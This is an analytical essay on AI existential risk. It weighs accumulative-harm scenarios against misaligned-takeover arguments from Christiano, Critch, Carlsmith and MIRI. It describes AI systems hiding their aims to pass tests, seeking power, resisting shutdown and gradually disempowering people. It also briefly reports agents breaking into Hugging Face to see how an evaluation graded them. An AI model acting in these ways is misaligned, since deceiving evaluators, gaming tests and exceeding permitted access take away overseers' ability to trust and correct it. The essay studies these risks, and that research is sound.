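Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, approached the subject from law and policy. They thought that researchers on existential risk concentrated too much on single events that could kill nearly everyone directly, such as a nuclear war or a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. An event like that would be enough to end humanity's prospects, but they argued that duller combinations of trouble could have the same result. They adapted a formula from the study of disasters:

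existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Benthall used almost the same formula to complain that nobody had defined the hazard. In this version, exposure is how much the hazard comes into contact with weaknesses in human institutions or habits. Liu and colleagues argued that people should look beyond the hazard, because halving the vulnerability lowers the product just as much as halving the hazard would. Nobody has figures to put into the formula, so it is more useful for listing what to fix than for calculating a probability.

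In the case of the false missile warning, the software's error is the hazard, the officers' trust in the software is a vulnerability, and the exposure depends on how many of the country's warnings pass through it. The government could make war less likely without improving the software, for example by requiring confirmation from a separate radar.

Liu and colleagues give examples involving "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task. Suppose a state uses AI to combine satellite images, hacked data and drone footage. It might catch someone engineering a plague, but it might also find the hidden nuclear weapons that a rival relies on to strike back. The rival, afraid of losing them, would have more reason to fire early in a crisis. Liu and colleagues also describe a slower process, in which unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda make the public anxious and distrustful.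 Governments pass hasty laws, countries cooperate less, and all are worse prepared for the next pandemic or climate emergency.

These examples rely on dangers outside AI, mainly war and disease. In them, AI makes an existing threat more likely or harder to handle, and whether humanity recovered would depend mostly on the threat itself.

### Many harms and one trigger

Kasirzadeh named the idea accumulative risk and gave a detailed account of how it could happen. It is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor. She contrasts it with decisive risk, an existential catastrophe caused by one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence taking over. Most people have pictured the danger as decisive, and the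 philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event.

A superintelligence would spread disruption everywhere from a single source, with nothing to check its growth. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb one part of society, such as banking or the news, and the disturbances then strengthen one another. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The first four stages below develop side by side:

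1. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda pollute the news until rational public debate is almost impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs.
3. Democracies adopt the mass surveillance of authoritarian states. People start to censor themselves, and software singles some of them out unfairly.
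4. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new ones appear, because AI systems handle their own maintenance, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy splits into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
6. The blackouts bring down markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Faults in hospital and communications software that had seemed minor become serious.
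7. Governments are too busy at home to respond together, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may collapse for good.

The first four stages contain most of the harms on the critics' lists, but the fifth is less ordinary. Kasirzadeh thinks a modest disturbance could, in theory, bring down a society that had become fragile enough, but her scenario uses a coordinated attack on three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The scenario therefore does little to show that the accumulated harms would determine whether a society survives, although it does show how they could slow the recovery and make later conflicts more dangerous.

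### Prosperity without control

Anyone can see that things are going wrong in the MISTER scenario, but other researchers worry about a future in which people seem to be doing well.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of message and count which ones work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would make society better is much harder, because no quick test can tell him. AI can try far more strategies than people can, which widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may suppress them instead, and a company that uses it to raise profits may manipulate its customers and regulators. OpenAI's agents gave a crude example of pursuing a measure when they broke into Hugging Face to find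 out how an evaluation was grading them.

For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated to correct without AI, which needs a measurable goal of its own. People may keep getting richer for some time, but they gradually lose the ability to decide where society is heading.

Christiano's second story is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the versions that perform best in training. A system that sought influence for its own purposes would perform well in order to get more responsibility, and tests of its behaviour might only reward it for seeming harmless. Companies and governments would give such systems more and more to do. At some point society would depend on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together, and the systems would no longer gain anything by cooperating. A war, a natural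 disaster or a cyberattack could then set off a series of failures, after which people would face systems too sophisticated to get rid of. Even without a disaster, military leaders might one day give an order and find that the automated army ignored it.

Andrew Critch explains the loss of control by competition between companies. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls his story the production web:

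1. Software companies sell an AI "management assistant" that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotics trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else.
4. They sell people goods at very low prices. They also stop using ordinary money, which leaves regulators without a paper trail, and courts struggle to find any harm to consumers.
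5. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them.
6. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch retells the story with AI replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. The ending is the same because competitive pressure causes it, not any particular company. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He concludes that correcting or shutting down one AI system might achieve little while the pressure remains.

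But competition alone does not explain the ending. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, but it would not use up the oxygen its shareholders need. Critch explains the ending by giving the companies' software goals that nobody fully understands, which is a form of misalignment. Without those goals, the story would need owners who each profit from damage that everyone shares, as polluters do now, and governments that never make them stop.

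Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason, which they think matters more, is that these institutions cannot function without human work and thought, though AI could change that.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Companies sell coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and companies lose much of their reason to make what people want. The change might look good at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken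 over all of them.

States need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which depend on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies that used AI to police the streets might resemble one, and it could predict protests and stop them early. The comparison is suggestive, but a state's need for taxpayers is not the only thing that keeps it accountable. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

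They also make a less familiar argument about culture. Until now ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even after ruining the people who held it. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data for later models, and other companies' models could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

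Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could be mild or severe. People might live comfortably but have little say in anything, or they might struggle to afford land, energy and food in a very rich economy. In either case, every AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

### How capable the AI has to be

Several of these stories involve AI far more capable than today's, not ordinary software, even though none of them begins with an evil robot.

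| Account | AI it assumes | What could make the damage permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Narrow systems, much like those in use now | The war or disease that AI made more likely |
| Kasirzadeh | Agents almost everywhere, and AI that maintains itself and replaces 40% of jobs | Many institutions failing together |
| Christiano, on easy measures | AI that reasons better than people about how to reach measurable goals | A system too complicated for people to repair |
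| Christiano, on seeking influence | AI that can hide its aims and outwit those who check it | Systems that people cannot remove |
| Critch | Companies that mine, build and manufacture without people | Companies that people depend on and cannot stop |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI that does nearly all human work better or more cheaply | People with nothing left to bargain with |

Only the first row requires no important advance in AI. Much of the MISTER scenario is also possible with current systems, including the propaganda, the surveillance and some of the hacking, but its job losses require more capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that can replace people at almost everything, though their argument doesn't require a sudden leap in ability or AI that plots against people. Assuming AI can replace people this widely is as demanding as the assumption behind many takeover stories. Today's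 agents fall far short of that ability, since mines and power plants still need people.

Readers have often missed this in Christiano's post. A Vox article described his story about easy measures as one in which people become irrelevant without necessarily dying out. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording misled people into thinking that no robot armies would seize control. Christiano agreed that such armies were an important part of his story about seeking influence. He also conceded that a robot takeover would soon follow the slow decline, perhaps within about a year. The post is therefore partly about how a takeover could begin.

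In his 2020 summary of the discussion, Ben Pace adds that the post assumes fairly gradual progress, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" growth would be much faster than any the world economy has experienced.

Someone who thinks that AI will never match people at most tasks can consistently reject the arguments of Christiano, Critch and Kulveit and still worry about the chains that Liu and colleagues describe. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is also stronger here than against an AI that escapes from a laboratory. Companies and governments have to reorganize around AI before they stop needing people, and if that takes decades, people will have that long to respond.

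### From serious damage to permanent damage

All these researchers claim that the result could be an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could never recover, so they have to show more than a terrible disaster. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects around 10% of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery. Their historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

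Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine this last step in detail. They distinguish three permanent outcomes, each of which requires its own explanation:

- Human extinction means that nobody is left alive. People live all over the world and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, so the explanation has to cover them all.
- Irreversible collapse means that survivors can never regain the capacity for a viable civilization. Failure to rebuild after a hundred years would not prove this.
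- Permanent disempowerment means that people lose their influence over civilization's direction and any realistic means of getting it back. Handing decisions to machines is not enough if people can still reverse the arrangement.

They express the total risk as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes if a civilization-scale catastrophe happens. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but if we invent a 20% chance of catastrophe and a Q of 90%, the first term is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9), or 2%. The second term covers a future like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people might lose control for good without any disaster. Leaving it out would mean assuming that this cannot happen.

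The formula also shows why recoverability can be misleading when considered alone. Suppose better safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 4%, mostly by preventing catastrophes from which people would have recovered. Q might fall from 90% to 75%, which looks worse, but the first term would fall from 2% to 1%.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains why a collapse might spread across the world, but not why it would be permanent. Most of those economies and supply chains recovered within a few years. Grey and Segerie also note an analysis that put the chance of civilization never recovering from a collapse extremely low.

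Sienicki and Sienicki argue that after a disaster a society may still have its engineers, equipment and knowledge but lack the communications and trusted authorities to bring them together. This would help her case, because MISTER's propaganda and distrust would do this kind of damage. That damage could make a collapse last much longer, although survivors would still have centuries to learn to cooperate again.

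Accounts that assume very capable AI better explain why a catastrophe could be permanent than accounts that require less of AI, but they depend on systems that do not yet exist. AI systems that had taken over an army might resist people who tried to regain control, whereas Europeans rebuilding after the Black Death faced no such resistance from the plague. A population whose work nobody needed would also have little to bargain with, however long it waited.

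### Whether people would notice and correct the harm

Slow harm gives people time to act. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says their scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects organized resistance like that of the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of it in the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on AI, and in activists who have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data.

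Jedlička also doubts that humans would lose influence uniformly across the world, because he thinks countries would adopt AI at different speeds and respond to it differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over the economy and public debate.

His criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and includes protests in her scenario. But her protests only deepen the crisis, so his main point holds. His examples are less reassuring than they seem, because resistance does not always lead to correction. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. He also warns that conflict over AI could itself become one of the greatest disruptions, before the technology reaches the level people fear. The safety rules that Narayanan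 and Kapoor cite for steamboats and meatpackers are a better precedent, because governments fixed the problem and kept the industry.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would have to use the same institutions that AI was weakening. For example, a strike works only while the employer needs the workers. Some remedies would also move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. It could ban manipulative AI content, but that would give officials more power over what citizens read.

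Each step may also be hard to object to. A company automates one department because its rivals have, and its customers get a lower price. In Critch's version with automated banks, countries with loose rules attract the most productive companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules too. Christiano expects well-informed people would honestly disagree about whether life was getting better or worse. He adds that if officials handled small failures well, they might never have a medium-sized one as a warning.

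Dependence on an AI system can make it difficult to intervene even after people recognize the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization may keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. For example, a hospital might dismiss the staff who schedule operations and rely on an AI system instead. The director could still turn the system off, but only by cancelling operations. The hospital could avoid this by keeping some trained staff and practising working without the system, but that costs money every year and seems wasteful until the hospital needs it.

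In the comments under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman doubted that a slow decline could last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation, and that people who had lost the power to do this would soon lose nearly all their remaining power. He could imagine a mixed result, with AI systems in control of the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

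The dispute is largely about timing. At the beginning, people have plenty of power to change course but little evidence that they need to, and they may lose that power before they get the evidence. Jedlička's examples show that people often object before a technology has transformed their lives, but not that the objectors win. In these scenarios, they would have to win while employers and governments still needed them.

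### Consequences for the dismissal and priority claims

These accounts undercut the dismissal claim because they treat mundane dangers as part of the threat to humanity's survival. Even if no superintelligence ever takes over, a critic who concludes that humanity is safe would also have to show that people would correct the slower harms in time or recover from them.

The scenarios that need only today's AI do a poor job of explaining why the harm would be permanent, so they may well fall short of extinction. But they still describe disasters that could kill millions of people, and nobody could reasonably dismiss them for that reason.

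The same accounts can strengthen the priority claim. If propaganda and job losses make a society less able to survive a crisis, reducing them helps people now and may also prevent a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to pay as much attention to how social harms build up as to how a superintelligence could fail. Liu and colleagues warn that a technical fix for one dramatic hazard could give governments a false sense of security. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to people who have no work and cannot afford to live. It places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met, rather than in the AI itself.

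Critics such as Whittaker might not welcome this support, because it justifies preventing present harm partly as protection against a future collapse. Whittaker objects to treating harm as urgent only when it threatens everyone. The support would also change which harms got priority. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and her scenario concentrates on those that could damage whole systems. By that standard, insecure power grids and election propaganda would rank above a biased hiring program or a wrongly stopped benefit payment, however badly those hurt the people involved.

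## The view that dramatic scenarios need attention of their own

Some researchers think the worst danger would remain even if a government dealt with every item on the mundane list, including power grids and propaganda. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compares AI with nuclear power. Contamination from a reactor is hard to clean up, Carlsmith points out, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable AI system with the wrong goals would be trying to, and it would look for ways around the people who wanted to stop it. Carlsmith calls the damage from a meltdown or a plane crash passive, and most of the harms on the critics' lists are passive too. Biased benefits software, for example, doesn't resist when a court orders an agency to stop using it.

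### The case for a misaligned takeover

The argument has three main steps:

1. Developers train capable AI systems and cannot specify exactly what goals the systems end up with.
2. For most goals, a system that plans ahead will do better if it keeps power and avoids being switched off.
3. If the system is more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to correct a mistake in its goals.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the model's output scores well. Nobody writes the model's goal into code. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares runs, therefore describes AI systems as "grown". MIRI's researchers compare training with evolution. Natural selection rewarded only passing on genes, but it gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which once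 led them to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food. Training that rewards helpful answers might likewise produce a system that pursues something else that happened to coincide with helpful answers during training. Developers can check how a system behaves but have no dependable way to check what it is aiming at. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them (Fortune, 2026).

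Stuart Russell worries more about the King Midas problem, in which people choose a goal that leaves out something they value. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he objects to the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and let it optimize. He thinks this approach has already gone wrong on a small scale with social media algorithms, which were supposed to get more clicks and learned to manipulate what people want. MIRI's researchers consider the King Midas problem real but less urgent, because developers do not yet know how to make an AI adopt even a badly chosen goal.

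Narayanan and Kapoor argue that owners would soon redesign a robot that took its orders too literally. Their argument works well for a machine with a crudely stated objective, but less well for a system that learned a slightly wrong goal in training, because such a system might run errands perfectly for years. Similarly, a taste for sugar did people little harm until they could make as much of it as they liked.

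The argument that AI would seek power does not assume that it has human feelings. Yann LeCun has often argued that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that a machine will try to survive anyway, whatever its objective, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". MIRI's researchers give the example of Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans as soon as an opponent blocks them and never eases off, though it has no feelings about winning. Companies want this persistence in their products because a system that gave up at the first obstacle could not finish a long project.

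But Stockfish has never tried to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it plans only chess moves. The argument applies only to systems that know enough about the world to see how power would help them carry out their plans. Carlsmith therefore limits his version to systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

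The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a different objection. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the value that killing all humans is wrong. Russell's answer relies on what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17. A superintelligence could understand that people objected to its plan and still give their objections no weight.

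The thesis establishes that a brilliant system with terrible goals is possible, not that developers are likely to build one. A model that learns from human writing and human approval might absorb a good deal of human morality. MIRI's researchers reply that a model can pass an ethics test without having the values. That is true of people too, and it doesn't show that the model lacks them.

The last step is about correction. Engineers make most technologies safe by letting them fail and then fixing them. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, said that existential risks differ from others partly because trial and error is futile, since nobody can learn from an extinction. MIRI's researchers say that many problems with superintelligence will not appear in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try". Russell thinks switching off a superintelligence would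 be as hard as beating the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". These replies assume that people already face a system far more capable than they are, which defenders of the checkpoints argument would not grant.

Carlsmith's version relies less on a sudden leap. He thinks there could be many such systems, with warnings and attempts at correction along the way. He breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

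| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
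| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith called the figure "highly-unstable" and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. Doubling both 40% figures raises the result to about 21%, and halving them lowers it to 1.3%. The first premise looks much more likely now than it did in 2021, given what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes as leaps in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research. The other premises are harder to check in advance.

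Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than Carlsmith. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, and that such an AI would defeat humanity as easily as a chess program beats a grandmaster. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first two closely match the premises that Carlsmith gave 40%.

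The answer to the third question could change the answers to the others. If developers spend years working with systems that are dangerous but still beatable, they may learn enough to align the next ones, and the "first critical try" would not really be a first try. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that lessons from weaker systems won't apply to stronger ones. They offer some, such as the possibility that a system behaves well only until it is strong enough not to, but these reasons support serious concern better than near-certainty.

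### Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni

In Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey of researchers, Russell answered that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Etzioni counted that answer as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and therefore as evidence that Russell was not worried.

Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had asked experts only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether they were worried about it. By his method, even Bostrom would have counted as unconcerned, because Bostrom thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. They added that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

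Bostrom asked the 100 most cited AI researchers how human-level AI would affect humanity, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that it would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence than Etzioni's of what experts feared, but Dafoe and Russell's figure also combines two answers. Someone who expected mass unemployment could have chosen "on balance bad", so the figure does not show how many expected an existential catastrophe.

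They also rejected Etzioni's complaint that people who make gloomy predictions about AI overlook its benefits. An engineer who studies how a nuclear reactor might melt down, they argued, is not overlooking cheap electricity. Their warning against ruling out a technology also drew on nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

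Etzioni responded that November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he was delighted that everyone agreed on the need for data. He did not explain why an answer about timing should count as one about danger.

Russell later added to the point about timing in his reply to Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, arguing that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. He also thought the comparison was wrong, because nobody is trying to crowd Mars, while companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI. He compared this effort to moving the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

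### Likeness to a film

People who think the danger is real have warned one another about science fiction for over twenty years. In 2002 Bostrom described a "good-story bias". If films and novels shape what seems plausible, he argued, people will overestimate disasters that make good stories, such as an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes repel, and underestimate those that would be dull to watch.

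Bostrom's example of a boring disaster is humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. He thought that correcting for the bias should make people take such endings more seriously, and that it might raise their estimate of the total probability of an existential disaster. The bias is therefore a reason to doubt that there will be a long war against robots, but not a reason to think that biased software is the worst AI can do.

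Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, agreed that fiction distorts people's judgment and thought the problem was more fundamental. He complained that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people immediately mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argued that they treated the films almost as historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet. A novelist has to choose one course of events and fill it with details, and cannot write "I don't know". Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. A story with five independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, has about a 3% chance of being right about all of them.

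By this standard, some of the best-known warnings of a takeover also deserve suspicion. One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom, and complain that it relies on parables where readers would expect evidence. The three run a company that aims to automate work, and critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, wrote in *More Was Possible* that some of the book's examples "don't quite make sense". A story can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not that it is likely. If the story did not come true, that would not refute the general argument either, just as a wrong guess about a grandmaster's next move does not show that the grandmaster will lose.

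By the same reasoning, the idea of an AI takeover isn't false just because it resembles a film. Writers have imagined things that later happened and things that never will. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914 and a time machine in one of 1895. Szilard had read the 1914 novel before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and anyone who dismissed his idea because it sounded like Wells would have been wrong. Researchers have to study the training, goals and control of AI systems to find out whether a takeover is possible, just as physicists had to study neutrons to find out whether a chain reaction was.

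Films affect which questions people ask. Yudkowsky wrote that someone who wanted to corrupt the debate could hardly do better than to make everyone start by refuting *The Terminator*. He worried that starting there would make people think of "marching robot armies", and nineteen years later Trump assured Americans that robots would not be marching into their cities. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, is more relaxed about films and thinks people should treat apocalyptic ones as cautionary tales, according to *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026). This is reasonable if people use a film only as a prompt to ask what could go wrong, and look elsewhere for the answer.

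Carlos Orsi, a Brazilian journalist, tries to do without the films but still uses one to explain the danger. In *So, what's the beef with AI?* (2026), he considers extinction quite unlikely and tells readers to forget the evil machine that wants to enslave everyone. The first danger he lists in its place is "amoral efficiency", which he illustrates with HAL 9000, the computer that kills the astronauts in *2001* because it decides the mission will go better without them. On this reading, HAL kills because its goal leaves out something people value, not because it is evil, and this is the same danger Russell fears.

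### The authority of a calm voice

Listeners may trust someone who says the real danger is biased software over someone who says everybody may die only because the first sounds experienced and sensible and the second sounds like a crank. Ernest Rutherford also sounded sensible in 1933 when he dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", but the first nuclear reactor was running nine years later.

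The AI100 panel's 2016 report was careful about most subjects, but it stated that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell found no argument or evidence for the last three words. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure for cancer. The statement was only an opinion, but it sounded like a finding because it came from 17 experts in a Stanford report.

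Believers can also gain unearned authority from the style of their arguments. A list of numbered premises with a percentage beside each looks like engineering, and "5%" sounds more like a measurement than "I think this could happen". Carlsmith warns readers about this, but people who repeat his number often leave out the warning.

### Present harm and future harm

People may reason, without noticing, as though present harm made future harm less likely, which it does not. Yudkowsky (2008) describes research showing that people who had lived through small floods treated them as the worst that could happen and prepared only for more small ones. Dams made this worse, because once the regular floods stopped, people built on the flood plain. When a large flood came, it did so much damage that the average yearly loss went up. Someone who knows AI through chatbots that make things up and software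 that wrongly denies benefits might similarly treat those harms as the worst AI can do.

Humanity's survival so far does not prove much either. Orsi remarks that people who dismiss predictions of doomsday will be wrong exactly once. Bostrom argues more formally that any people who look back at their history will find that they survived it, however dangerous it was. This does not make doomsday likely, and most predictions of it have been worthless. But their failure is weak evidence about the next prediction, especially if it concerns a new technology.

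### A small chance of a very large loss

People who want extinction treated as a priority often argue from expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

A 1-in-1,000 chance of eight billion deaths has an expected loss of eight million deaths, about as many as occur on the world's roads in seven years. Nobody dies in the other 999 cases, but an insurer who ignored such unlikely losses could go bankrupt, and governments routinely pay to prevent disasters that will probably never happen.

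How much to spend depends on both this figure and how much difference the spending would make. A programme that reduced the chance from 0.1% to 0.09% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, while one that left it unchanged would save none. Work on a mundane harm may have a smaller expected benefit but a much better record of success.

A more basic objection is that this arithmetic could justify anything. Suppose somebody claims that painting houses green has a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, so by this reasoning governments should ban green paint. If we also count future generations, which might include a hundred trillion people, the expected loss rises to 100 million lives. Richards and colleagues had this problem in mind when they compared concern about extinction to Pascal's wager.

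The usual reply is that people who warn about AI think the chance of disaster is substantial. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Hubinger's estimate is in the same range. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes below 25%, but that the subject would deserve very serious attention even at 1%. On these estimates, the case for caution doesn't depend on an argument like Pascal's, just as a passenger doesn't need one to refuse to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

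However, the basis for these numbers is very weak. Hinton's estimate has changed a good deal. MIRI quotes him as calling 10% within 20 years reasonable, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. People also estimate different things. Dario Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, and Carlsmith's 5% covers a permanent loss of power that people might survive. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Ibrahim, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, says only that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more would be guessing.

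Her answer is probably the most defensible, but "not zero" is also true of the green paint. Nobody can describe how paint would end the world, whereas the argument for an AI takeover has identifiable steps, each of which some well-informed people accept. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined steps closely related to Carlsmith's and found the evidence concerning but inconclusive. That finding makes a probability of one in a million hard to justify, though it doesn't support 10% or any other particular number. Dismissing the danger because its expected loss is negligible requires a probability about as small as one in a million.

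### Alex Turner

Alex Turner quit his job as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind over a present harm, as he describes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In January 2026, after US Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed people, he began campaigning against Google's sale of cloud services to parts of the department. His campaign grew when the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful use" of their models, which would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

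Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language that would have ruled out such uses. Demis Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner. A few weeks later Google signed a deal that reportedly had even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. Turner left on 9 June without another job.

Autonomous weapons and surveillance have been on the critics' lists since at least 2017, but few of the critics have given up as much to oppose them as Turner did when he resigned. He also believes that AI "will go very wrong by default", as he put it in a profile for the Future of Life Institute. In a September 2026 reply to Timnit Gebru, who considers claims of existential risk overblown, he still ranked extinction above the harm he had resigned over.

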